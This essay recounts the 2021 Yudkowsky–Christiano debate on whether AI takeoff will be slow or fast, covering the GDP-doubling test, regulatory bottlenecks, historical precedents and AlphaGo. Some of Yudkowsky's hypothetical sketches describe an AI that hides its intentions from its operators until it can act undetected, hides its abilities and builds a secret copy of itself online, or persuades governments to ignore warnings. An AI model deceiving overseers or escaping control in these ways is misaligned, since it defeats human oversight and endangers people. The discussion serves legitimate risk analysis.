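# Yudkowsky's objections to Christiano's GDP-doubling test for AI takeoff

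## The doubling test and the argument behind it, 2018

Researchers who expect artificial intelligence to transform the world disagree about how abruptly it will do so. Takeoff is their term for the transition from AI with modest effects on the world to AI that transforms or ends it. For years they argued over whether takeoff would be slow or fast while meaning different things by both words. In February 2018 Paul Christiano, then working on alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend) at OpenAI, proposed a test that researchers could in principle apply using economic statistics. Roughly, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

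Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought no such four-year doubling would happen. He had been defending fast takeoff since at least 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog. According to Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky expected AI to go from roughly human to vastly superhuman in a few hours to a few years. Christiano later took up the gradualist side, though he still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

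On 14 September 2021, at the request of the researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section in a chat channel, typing his objections as he read. Christiano joined that night and they argued past midnight. They resumed on 20 and 21 September with Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. MIRI (2021) published the transcript of the first session on 22 November, as part of a series of chat logs that it left "deliberately highly unedited and raw".

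### The test and its arithmetic

World output, or gross world product, is the total inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. In *Takeoff speeds*, an essay posted on his blog on 24 February, Christiano (2018) defined slow takeoff as a forecast that the world economy will finish doubling over some four-year period before it first starts to double within a single year. He also claimed that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one. He thought output was a good barometer for the many other consequences of very powerful AI, including large military advantages.

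Doubling times are easier to picture as growth rates. An economy that doubles in *n* years at a steady pace grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 each year.

| Time for output to double | Steady annual growth |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

In the 2021 conversation, Christiano put current growth at 3 to 4% a year. Even a "slow" takeoff includes four years in which the world economy grows at around 19% a year, a rate it has never come near. Christiano's guess in the essay went beyond what the test requires. He expected very powerful AI to bring growth of perhaps 50% a year, and incredibly powerful AI to follow years later, rather than months or decades later.

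The four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling starts. If the two periods could overlap, any one-year doubling that did not follow a slump would be part of a four-year doubling. For example, if output grew at 3% a year for three years and then doubled in the fourth, it would multiply by about 2.2 over the four years. Requiring only that the four-year doubling finish before the one-year doubling finishes would not solve the problem. In this example, if growth is even through the last year, a four-year doubling is complete about ten months into that year, because output had already grown in the 3% years. One early reader of the essay thought the criterion allowed overlap and was therefore true by definition, before working out that the periods must not overlap.

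If output grows by 3, 5, 10, 20, 30, 60 and then 100% in successive years, the four years before the 100% year multiply it by 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.3 × 1.6, or about 2.7. Output has more than doubled in four years before it first doubles in one, so this path passes the test and counts as slow takeoff. If output instead grows by 3% every year until a year of 100% growth, the four years before the jump multiply it by only about 1.13, and the path fails.

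A takeoff can fail the test without being sudden in any ordinary sense. If annual growth runs 3%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and then 100%, output grows by a factor of 1.94 in the four years before the last, just short of doubling. This counts as fast takeoff under the test, even though the economy would have been visibly speeding up for years. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that little happens until the end.

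Christiano himself came to put weight on these borderline cases. The forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argued that AI could improve steadily and still make up a small part of the economy until just before it became transformative. Christiano replied in the comments with a simple model in which AI substitutes perfectly for human work, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then begins when AI output equals human output and ends when it is three times as large, which takes the total from two units to four. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about an eightieth of human output, so the total rose from roughly one unit to two over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output brings that rise to slightly more than a doubling, so the path narrowly passes the test. If AI output had instead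 multiplied by ten every year, the one-year doubling would have begun when AI output was still about an eighth of human output, after four years in which the world economy grew by only about a quarter, and the path would have failed the test.

So on this model the result depends on whether AI output grows by more or less than a factor of three a year. Christiano expected reality to be somewhat slower than the model, mainly because people and AI systems produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone. But he still raised his probability of fast takeoff, as the test literally defines it, from the 30% he gave at the time of the essay to 40–50%. Almost all of that probability was on outcomes close to the boundary between fast and slow. He also thought the result might depend on accounting, since research done by AI could be worth a great deal or rather little depending on how it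 is priced against other mental work.

### Precedents

The essay's criterion uses doublings over one year and four years, but the same ratio can be looked for at any scale. To find out whether output had ever doubled this abruptly before, the research group AI Impacts searched historical estimates of world output for any doubling in *n* years that began before output had ever completed a doubling in 4*n* years or less (*Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, 2020).

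AI Impacts lists two cases. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, and had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. That period includes the beginnings of agriculture, around 9000 BC. For this older case, AI Impacts had to extrapolate from the pace of growth just before 10,000 BC, at which a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years. Output doubled again in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before, but this case narrowly fails because output had doubled within an earlier 1,200-year stretch, ending in 1200. Output shrank between 1100 and 1300, so the later doubling looks more like a recovery than a takeoff.

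The list includes nothing from the last five thousand years, not even the Industrial Revolution. The two cases it does include rest on thin data, mostly a series by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, which has few points that far back and seems to derive early output from population by assuming that output per person hardly changed. AI Impacts also warned in May 2020 that the spreadsheet behind the count was temporarily wrong. Still, the result was awkward for Christiano, who had described the factor of four as a threshold set to break any plausible historical precedent. When someone pointed him to the count, he agreed that this had been wrong, but suspected that better data would make those early accelerations look less sharp. Fast takeoff by his definition would be extraordinarily fast in calendar time, but growth may have followed a curve of the same shape once or twice before, around the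 invention of farming.

### Why Christiano expected the slower doubling first

The case in *Takeoff speeds* for expecting a four-year doubling first is short:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, because the worse version is easier to build.
2. The slightly worse AI will already be worth an enormous amount. Christiano expected it to bring growth almost as fast, and military capabilities almost as great, as the incredibly powerful one.
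3. People will see this coming and invest early. If it pays to raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it almost certainly paid someone six months earlier to raise half as much for an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", and collect six months of absurd profits.
4. Large economic effects therefore arrive before the incredibly powerful AI does.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step, which is close to a truism about engineering. The argument depends most on the second, and Yudkowsky attacked that step hardest, citing forerunners that were nearly complete but had almost no effect on the world. The third explains why a valuable AI would not sit unused in a laboratory. It assumes that investors can recognise the right technology and are allowed to sell what it makes.

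The four steps also give only the order of events. "Before" could mean five years or five days, and the doubling test requires a gap of years. Christiano did expect a gap that long, but that is a further claim about how fast AI improves and spreads once it is valuable.

Christiano drew his evidence from the history of technology. When he announced the essay, he wrote that the basic argument had a great track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Most of the essay goes through reasons why AI might be another exception, and his replies tend to argue that a weaker version of whatever is supposed to arrive all at once will arrive earlier. For example, he argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. He also argued that because today's AI takes a long time to deploy and very powerful AI will take little, AI in between should take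 an intermediate time. He answered the idea that general intelligence depends on a single missing insight by saying that technologies seldom work like that, and he asked its defenders for their best historical examples.

Christiano found the comparison between chimpanzees and humans hardest to answer. The two have similar brains, yet only humans develop advanced technology. If the last AI before the incredibly powerful one were like a chimp compared with a human, it would be nearly useless and takeoff would probably be fast. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimps for doing science or making technology, so a small change could unlock a lot of unused ability at once. AI developers select for usefulness from the start, so they should not leave such easy gains unused. This reply explains away the one great jump in intelligence on record, but it doesn't show that AI will avoid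 another.

### What "slow" means

Christiano knew that "slow" was a misleading word for a takeoff that includes 19% growth, which is slow only by comparison. One of his headings is "Slower takeoff means faster progress". He thought the two camps agreed fairly well about what happens after superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and disagreed about what happens before it. If superintelligence arrives in 2040, say, a slow takeoff means that AI has been remaking the economy since the middle of the 2030s, while a fast one means that 2039 may look much like 2018, except that someone is about to gain an overwhelming advantage. AI therefore has a larger effect, sooner, if takeoff is slow. This mattered in practice to Christiano because the speed of takeoff determines whether people will have to handle the most dangerous systems in an ordinary world or in one where, as he put it,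 "crazy stuff is already happening".

Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous. He objected that the two sides don't share a fixed date for the arrival of superintelligence, because the date depends on one's beliefs about how intelligence scales. Counting from the present, people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects later than people who expect a fast one. On the graph he thought correct, the slow-takeoff line starts to rise shortly before the fast-takeoff line peaks, and reaches its own peak later.

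Both statements can be true because they hold different dates fixed. Christiano's is about how much warning there will be before superintelligence, while Yudkowsky's is about how soon anything large happens. A reader who hears only the word "slow" is likely to conclude that there are decades left. A later forum post, *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, proposes "smooth" and "sharp" for this reason.

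Yudkowsky also asked whether world output would count as having doubled in a year if an AI killed everyone and consumed the solar system within a few days. He was willing to say yes, and on that reading he would happily argue that no four-year doubling would come first, since he expected growth to stay near its usual rate until the end. Alexander reads the test similarly, counting output as the surviving AIs might measure it. If output has to mean goods and services for living people, a world that ends this way never has a one-year doubling, and the test cannot classify its takeoff as slow or fast.

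## The objection that regulation and slow adoption keep growth on trend, September 2021

Christiano's essay describes fast takeoff as growth that goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky did not see this as his view. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), the log of the first session, he wrote that on his main forecast "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead", with no period of 3,000% growth. He gave the 5% from memory and Christiano corrected it to 3–4% later that night, but both figures describe ordinary growth.

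Yudkowsky called the absence of a four-year doubling before the end "massively overdetermined", meaning that several separate reasons each led to it. Two of them concern the economy more than AI. The law stops people from using much of what technology already offers, and world output is the sum of so many things that improving one of them hardly changes the total.

### What the law allows

Yudkowsky's favourite example was vaccines. He said that scientists could already design one in a day and then spent years getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would get it to market barely any sooner. Part of that delay is the time trials take to show whether a vaccine works. No change in the law would remove that part, but neither would faster design, so the example still supports his conclusion.

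Yudkowsky also argued that if doubling output mattered so much to governments, they could open their borders and let people build houses. They forbid both, and he expected them to forbid AIs from building houses too. He thought flawless AI translation might arrive years before the end, but it would leave most barriers to trade and cross-border hiring in place because they are not language barriers.

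When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 21 September, Yudkowsky compared GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to a car that drives itself well in 99% of road situations and is "economically almost worthless". He said that a country that allowed new cities could build a fenced one for such cars, with no human drivers, which would make the cars very valuable. He found it plausible that in a "neighboring branch of reality", with open borders and no legal limits on the supply of housing and medicine, output would double before artificial general intelligence (AGI) had a major impact, though maybe not within four years. Christiano thought GPT-3 had few uses simply because it was still "really dumb".

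These examples pose a dilemma for anyone who expects a four-year doubling, because AI too weak to get round the obstacles would leave growth on trend, while AI strong enough to get round them quickly, despite officials' resistance, would in Yudkowsky's view already be strong enough to be lethal. He compared this to digital money. Nobody could profit from a version of e-gold, an early digital currency, that was 10% better, because e-gold was already illegal. Somebody had to invent Bitcoin, which held off regulators long enough to grow to a trillion dollars.

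Yudkowsky did sketch a science-fiction scenario in which growth gets past these barriers. A group uses an advanced language model on Twitter to persuade voters and politicians in a few rich countries to accept open borders and housebuilding, and world output doubles in four years. AGI arrives only at the end of those four years, and then everyone dies anyway. Yudkowsky thought that passing the doubling test in this way would change nothing important.

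Bitcoin was also his main exception to the rule that regulators stop things, and his other exceptions were also products that hardly anyone needs a permit to sell. If he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose chatbot companions or coding tools such as Codex, OpenAI's new programming model. He thought companions might become a hundred-billion-dollar industry and the subject of a moral panic within ten years. But a hundred billion dollars is about a thousandth of world output, so an industry of that size could appear suddenly without taking growth off trend.

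### Bottlenecks

Yudkowsky argued that growth would meet obstacles even under perfect laws. World output is the sum of more small things than almost any other statistic, and most products pass through several interdependent stages of production. If one stage becomes ten times faster, the others still limit how quickly the product is finished. He guessed that ten times as many programmers would not raise world output much, though he admitted he could easily be wrong. He expected AI to have little effect on output until it could bypass the human economy and start its own.

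Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, put rough numbers on this kind of bottleneck. Suppose AI takes over a fraction *x* of the economy's tasks and does each at least as well as people did. People can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − *x*). Output rises further if AI does far more of its tasks than people did, but the tasks that still need people limit the gain. Under Davidson's best guess for how tightly they limit it, unlimited AI labour multiplies output by at most 1/(1 − *x*)³.

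| Share of tasks AI has taken over | Smallest rise in output | Largest rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 2-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

By these formulas, AI has to take over between a fifth and a half of all tasks before output doubles. Machines and buildings add another limit. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI able to do all mental work, but with no extra physical capital, would raise output about sixfold. These rough estimates support Yudkowsky's objection if AI improves only a few steps in production, but weaken it if AI takes over a large part of the economy. So bottlenecks alone can't keep growth on trend for long. The argument must also assume that people won't let AI do that much, or that the world will end first.

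### Growth that needs no permit

Yudkowsky asked where there was room for a general AI revolution, short of AI that could overthrow governments. Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines, and the computers and everything else that goes into data centres. He granted that some jurisdictions would refuse to build such things, but thought it unlikely that the whole world would.

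Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world rejects open borders, and that regulators everywhere make the same mistakes "with an almost perfect precision". This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a government that refuses migrants gives up income its voters may never miss, while one that refuses automated factories may see a rival build them and gain exports and weapons. A single large country that allowed such factories would also undermine his forecast more than a single country with open borders would.

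Ajeya Cotra thought enormous gains could come entirely from industries that face little regulation and don't deal with consumers, such as hardware and software research, manufacturing and shipping logistics. She pointed out that Google was already using machine learning to share out work among its own AI chips, and that programmers were starting to hand routine coding to Codex. Yudkowsky objected that sharing out work among chips could only ever save so much. Cotra answered that she hadn't meant it could grow to a huge size, only that nobody had stopped Google from doing it and probably nobody would stop better versions.

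Christiano did not see why Yudkowsky kept talking about houses and healthcare, which are slow and difficult to expand, have little effect on other industries, and are not where anyone expected explosive growth to start. Cotra agreed that the opportunities for AI outside its own industry were in things like manufacturing, not healthcare. Christiano was interested in the industry, then worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, that makes computing hardware and the factories, data centres and solar panels needed to produce and run it. He cared less about whether human welfare would rise sharply during the transition or only afterwards.

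If much of the economy stays closed to AI, the industries open to it must grow very fast to double total output in four years. Suppose law and custom close 80% of the economy to AI, and that part grows at 3% a year. If total output starts at 100, the closed part grows from 80 to 90 in four years. The open part must then grow from 20 to 110 for the total to reach 200, a 5.5-fold increase, or about 53% a year. The same arithmetic applies to countries. If those producing a fifth of world output welcome AI and the others keep it out, the welcoming countries must grow 5.5-fold.

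Falling prices make the target harder to reach. The calculation above values everything at first-year prices, but statisticians update their prices, and whatever AI makes abundant tends to become cheap. Davidson notes that the share of GDP paid for tasks shrinks after AI automates them. Suppose prices in the open part fall just fast enough to keep it at 20% of all spending, however much it produces. Its growth rate then has a weight of only one fifth in measured growth, so its output has to expand about twentyfold in four years, more than doubling every year, for measured output to double. The calculation above is closer to the truth if people spend more on these goods as they get cheaper, which is plausible for chips and robots.

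By Christiano's own figures, it would be hard for computing alone to double world output in four years. He thought that making and researching hardware and software would probably be 10–20% of world output by the time AI took over improving AI. If the industry rose to that share from less than 1% in four years, while everything else grew at 3% a year, total output would rise by only about 25–40%. He added that "alien accountants", valuing these companies by what they were about to become, would put them at more than 80% of the total. But the doubling test uses output, so a four-year doubling would also require the factories, robots and power plants on his list to grow very fast.

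### Concessions on both sides

Christiano thought a hard takeoff was unlikely, but he accepted that it would be "very likely" if people would not or could not use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. By then the unused systems would be powerful, and researchers would get their help all at once.

He also described the most extreme fast takeoff he found plausible. In it, AI output doubles once a year while people still do the research. Then AI takes over the research, and the next doublings take six months, three months and so on. This all happens in software, so quickly that the physical economy changes only afterwards. He called this view "kind of unlikely but at least coherent". It is close to Yudkowsky's picture, in which growth stays on trend until the end, but it includes a year of warning for anyone who watches the research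 rather than the economy.

World output had never seemed relevant to Yudkowsky, because he thought doubling the amount of hardware might bring the end only about three months closer, where Christiano guessed a year. But Yudkowsky granted that chip production would matter more if AI improved every stage of it and nothing else held it up. He imagined that computing production started at 2.5% of world output and quadrupled, raising total output by only 10%, though the quadrupling itself would add 7.5%. To him this would start to look like part of a "foom", his word for AI improving AI very rapidly, with each gain speeding up the next. A 10% rise is far short of a doubling, so the doubling test would miss the change both men were considering.

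The objection also made the dispute harder to settle by betting. Christiano had expected someone who believed in sudden jumps to predict sudden fortunes, such as a previously unknown company with a product worth $100 billion a year. He came away thinking that Yudkowsky did not predict this, because Yudkowsky expected regulation and general sluggishness to keep even a nearly lethal AI from earning much. If so, a lack of sudden fortunes would not be evidence for or against Yudkowsky's view.

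### Whether output is the right thing to measure

Nine months before these conversations, Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that researchers should stop defining takeoff by economic growth. He wrote that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this point and any acceleration of growth, but they might be different advances, with different delays. Anyone who expects the two to happen at about the same time has to show that the abilities involved are closely related and that the delays are similar.

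Kokotajlo listed ways the point of no return could come before AI speeds up the world economy. Gaining political power might take one very clever system that costs a million dollars a day to run, while speeding up the world economy takes AI cheaper than the millions of workers it replaces. Takeovers can also be quick. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, which is little time to design and test new products and build the factories. An AI with bad aims might not need to conquer anyone if it could persuade governments to keep ignoring people who warn about it. Rival powers might also hoard their best AI and keep it off the market. Kokotajlo later added Yudkowsky's point about red tape to the list.

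He also cited the precedent of European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and other peoples could do little to reverse it. Yet world output still seemed to be on its old trend, and growth picked up strongly only around 1850. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one reader disputed this with population figures. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Even 0.14% was well above the earlier average, since that rate would have multiplied the population about 4,000 times between 5000 BC and AD 1000, and the usual estimates are nearer 50. On that reading, the acceleration was well under way by 1700. Kokotajlo answered that the point of no return had already passed by then, but conceded that the precedent supported him less than he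 had thought.

The essay as a whole did not persuade Christiano. In a later review of it, Kokotajlo reported that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, partly because companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier products. That would let them deploy one system widely, and speed up the economy, in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. This is the strongest answer to the general worry about slow adoption, but it doesn't address delays caused by law.

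In place of output, Kokotajlo proposed five things to watch in the period before the point of no return:

- whether smaller failures give warning of larger ones
- how much the leading AI systems differ from one another
- how worried people are
- how many projects share the lead
- how strange the world has already become

These are closer to what people want to know when they ask about takeoff, but he admitted that nobody can look them up in a table of statistics.

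Davidson wanted a measure that he could still model. He considered the time growth takes to rise from 5% to 30% a year, which is easy to measure, but bottlenecks could delay that rise long after AI had become extremely capable. He instead chose the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do it within a year if they made it a priority. The first milestone corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, whether or not it is deployed.

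His best guess for the gap was three years, with a 10% chance that it would be under four months and a 10% chance that it would be over twenty years. Regulation can't hold this measure down the way it does GDP, because a task counts once AI could profitably take it over. But it is hard to tell in practice what share of tasks AI could do, and the economy keeps adding new tasks.

Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of repair in advance. Discussing Christiano's essay in 2021, he predicted that someone would offer to drop GDP from the argument, and wrote that "you should be doubting the whole way of thinking". He thought that only someone who expected smooth technological progress to have smooth effects would have chosen a measure that needed so many extra assumptions about adoption, and that changing the measure would not correct that expectation. The criticism applies to Davidson's model, which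 assumes that AI improves continuously with more computing power and better algorithms. It applies much less to Kokotajlo, who thought a very sudden takeoff was a real possibility.

But if regulators keep AI out of the economy, output stays on trend whether AI improves over ten years or overnight, so a badly chosen measure is not evidence that AI will improve in jumps. Cotra noticed this in the second session, when Christiano and colleagues were discussing how long AI would take to go from below human ability to far above it. She pointed out that Yudkowsky allowed anything from two hours to a couple of years, and that Christiano also expected about a couple of years. She suspected that much of their disagreement was about how strongly earlier systems would affect the world. Christiano ruled out two hours, because an AI that could improve itself to that level in two years would come before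 one that could do it in two hours. Yudkowsky agreed about the order, but not that the slower AI would clearly come more than two years earlier.

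## The objection that a capability jump needs no profitable precursor, September 2021 to June 2022

Yudkowsky and Christiano's disagreement about how long a slowly self-improving AI would precede a fast one is about AI itself, and would remain even if every government let companies sell whatever they built. Christiano's argument in his 2018 essay depends on the claim that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly powerful one would already be worth almost as much. In their first session, Yudkowsky called this "a massively invalid reasoning step". He thought the essay kept relying on the intuition that a precursor, or earlier system, with 95% of a later system's technology should have at least 10% of its impact.

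### From technology to impact

Yudkowsky saw several ways for a precursor to have almost no impact. It can contain 19 of the 20 ideas behind the later system and still be far worse at the job. It may also be too weak to act on the abilities it has. He imagined an AI that wants to act without its operators finding out. While it can conceal only 95% of what its actions mean, it does nothing because it expects them to catch it, and it strikes once it can conceal everything. The weaker version might exist only two hours before the stronger one, and nobody would see it do anything.

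Self-improvement could also greatly increase an AI's impact with little change in its technology. In one of Yudkowsky's sketches, a laboratory has an AI that tentatively helps to build smaller AIs. The next generation is much better at rebuilding itself, and the excited researchers give it ten times the computing power. It becomes general enough to realise that it should hide its abilities, then builds a secret version of itself elsewhere on the internet. The earlier AI, which only helped with small experiments, had most of the same technology but hardly any of the impact.

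Yudkowsky offered these as possible cases, not as forecasts. One possible case where the premise holds and the conclusion fails is enough to show that the conclusion doesn't follow. To show that such cases are likely, he also needed examples from history.

Christiano did not accept the inference as his own, and he had no strong view about shares of technology. He claimed that whatever the world-ending system does, "there were earlier systems that could do practically the same thing". A precursor that has 19 of the 20 ideas but can't do the job is not a counterexample to this claim. To refute it, Yudkowsky needed cases where something suddenly did an important job that nothing before it had come close to doing.

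### The historical cases

Yudkowsky relied most on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. He wrote that chimps have at least 95% of the "brain tech" but less than 10% of the environmental impact. Christiano had already answered in his essay that evolution never selected chimps for usefulness. Yudkowsky replied that the comparison is still evidence about which minds are possible. He argued that evolution adds only a few genes at a time, so if humans gained so many abilities at once, some fairly small change to a chimp-like brain must produce them all. AI researchers could come across a similar change, whatever they were aiming for.

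In the second session, Christiano disputed the leap itself. He guessed that humans differ from chimps mainly in brain size, and that brains had been growing faster and faster in both primates and birds long before humans appeared. Yudkowsky objected that elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours. He argued that if size were enough, elephants or large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, so our ancestors must have had better algorithms. Cotra pointed out that this was an argument for an innovation somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, not between chimps and humans. Yudkowsky conceded that his model did not require the later innovation in the same way.

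That concession weakens the example. If chimps already had the important algorithms, humans came from millions of years of scaling them up, which is roughly how Christiano expects AI to develop. But Yudkowsky noted that someone watching only the effect on the rest of the world would have seen little until about 20,000 years ago. Christiano thought the speedup would have been visible in brains and culture long before that.

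Nuclear technology is a better case of a sharp threshold. Yudkowsky wrote that "one hour earlier" than the first reactor's startup at the University of Chicago, there was a pile almost able to sustain a chain reaction. But the reactor was an experiment, and the bomb came more than two years later, from a project that Christiano estimated cost tens of billions of dollars. He added that the United States then accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He thought a few more years and a few tens of billions more would have made the bomb a significant but "not totally insane" improvement in destruction per dollar. He considered the nuclear case the outer limit of what was plausible for AI. It shows that nature contains thresholds, but not that a small group can cross one at low cost and get all the benefits at once.

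The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that "flew but 80% slower". Christiano replied that the Flyer had to get much better before it mattered, and that flying became an industry along the way. In a later session with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Cotra explained that Christiano expected smooth progress on things many people were trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, whereas hardly anyone had been trying to improve the height flown. The Flyer is therefore evidence that abilities can appear suddenly, but not that their impact is sudden too; if anything, it is evidence against that. This may not carry over to AI, because an aeroplane can't design a better aeroplane, as an AI might design a better AI. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued in the same session that the crudeness of a first prototype depends mostly on the technology, so we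 can learn little from the first flight about how powerful the first general AI would be.

Yudkowsky's commercial examples were Bitcoin and Amazon. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and no earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value. These cases show that having almost all of the ideas behind a success can be worth nothing. But Bitcoin and Amazon both started small and took years to become valuable, so the early version of each was a less valuable precursor of the later one.

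### The reactor analogy

Christiano argued in his essay that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that even simple, continuous models of self-improvement don't behave smoothly, and compared them to a nuclear reactor. A neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons in the next generation per neutron in the current one. If *k* is below 1, a chain started by one neutron dies out after producing an average total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, including the first.

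| Multiplication factor | Total neutrons from one |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 1.001 | No limit |

Raising a nuclear reactor's neutron multiplication factor by 0.2%, from 0.999 to 1.001, turns a chain reaction that ends after about a thousand neutrons into one that keeps growing. If each improvement to an AI makes further improvements possible, a small increase in the number of further improvements could have the same effect. A developer could see only modest returns from self-improvement until just before those returns began to grow rapidly.

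The analogy leaves open how long AI would take to cross such a threshold. The total rises a hundredfold as the factor goes from 0.9 to 0.999, so anyone who measured it regularly would see the threshold coming, unless a single new system jumped from 0.9 to 1.1. Growth just past the threshold can also be slow. At a factor of 1.001, the neutron population takes about 690 generations to double. In a reactor that takes a minute or less, but if each round of AI improvement took a week, doubling would take 13 years. A sudden foom therefore needs very short rounds or a factor that quickly rises well above 1, and the physics of uranium is not evidence that AI will have either.

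Yudkowsky offered some evidence about speed. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their mental systems to being barely able to build AI, a very short time by evolutionary standards. By analogy, he suggested that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement would arrive a month, or perhaps an hour, before AI that is great at it. This assumes that AI research is to AI what evolution was to humans, and Christiano thought that comparison supported the opposite conclusion.

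### When AI overtakes its researchers

Christiano replied that AI doing the research alone would at first improve AI much more slowly than people already do, so it would change little. It would take over the research when it was about as fast as they are. In his most extreme scenario, each doubling therefore takes a year until that point, then six months, three months and so on. These shorter doublings add up to one year, so the end is extremely fast, but the acceleration starts from a familiar pace. Christiano asked why AI would overtake people only when it "takes it 10 seconds to double in capability instead of 1 year". He said human culture overtook evolution when it became as fast as evolution, not when it was infinitely fast.

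Yudkowsky doubted that "the speed of AI progress" meant anything definite, and asked what the vertical axis of a graph would be. Christiano suggested the computing power needed to do a fixed task. For one standard image recognition test, the amount needed to train a model had been halving roughly every year. Yudkowsky thought this would be a "cool thing to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important.

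On 21 September Christiano put the argument in terms of "time to foom", the time an AI would need to improve itself to a vastly superhuman level without help. He guessed that this time was halving each year. Two years is 8,760 times as long as two hours, so getting from one to the other takes about 13 halvings. At that rate, a system that needs two years would appear about 13 years before one that needs two hours, and would finish improving itself long before the second system existed.

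If someone starts each system as soon as it exists, neither of these finishes first. Earlier systems can start sooner but take longer to finish. If the time to foom halves every year, the first to finish is a system that needs about 17 months. A two-hour foom could come first only if that time were halving about every hour and a half. So if the curve is smooth, Christiano's conclusion holds even if his guess about the rate is badly wrong.

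Yudkowsky rejected this curve for the time an AI needs to foom. He thought GPT-3 would not foom even if it had about a billion times longer to think than the systems of 30 years later, so its time to foom was infinite. Cotra suggested that both men expected the time to foom to drop at some point from infinity to a finite number. Yudkowsky expected the first finite number to be fairly small, while Christiano expected it to be large and then to shrink. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement. The argument about halvings depends on the first finite number being large, because if the first AI that can foom at all can do it in a day, no slower one comes earlier.

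Even Christiano's smooth curve doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. In the software-only scenario, which he called unlikely but coherent, world output stays on trend until after AI has taken over the research. If output then doubles within a year, the takeoff fails the doubling test, even though the software improved gradually until its last year. He thought this unlikely partly because people and AI working together should be faster than AI alone, so AI would speed up research well before it could replace the researchers.

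### AlphaGo

One recent jump the two men could quantify was AlphaGo, a program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built to play the board game Go. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Yudkowsky thought it had surprised people who believed in smooth progress. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump and tried to work out its size.

Go programs had improved by about one stone (one step on the game's handicap scale) a year since 1980, and by 2012 they had reached a strong amateur level. The first version of AlphaGo, about four years later, was four or five stones stronger, close to the trend. AlphaGo Zero, a successor that Christiano called AlphaZero, gained about eight more. He judged it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend, attributed about three of those to extra computing power, and estimated that it was five or six years ahead of schedule.

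Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the measure with hindsight, to make the result look predictable. He said the obvious measure was Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Christiano redid the estimate using Elo. DeepMind put the new system about 3,200 points above the 2012 program, and programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. At that rate the gain should have taken 16 years, but it took about five, so the system was 11 years ahead of schedule. Christiano lowered this to seven to nine years to allow for better hardware and for exaggeration in DeepMind's method. He then settled on ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5".

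So Yudkowsky was right that the jump was large, though it came from the whole series of programs rather than from the one that first beat a professional. Christiano's explanation, which did not depend on the jump's size, was that very few people had worked on Go before DeepMind moved the problem from individual programmers to a large team. He expected such jumps where investment is light, and he expected investment in AI to be heavy by the time AI could transform the world. A newcomer would then be competing with an industry that had spent trillions of dollars on research.

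### Whether everyone will know the path

Yudkowsky did not think heavy spending on AI would prevent a surprise. Companies were investing billions in better software when AlphaGo appeared, but no other team with similar size and hardware was building anything like it. He thought a trillion dollars could likewise go into AI research while the system that ends the world is a strange prototype built outside the main effort.

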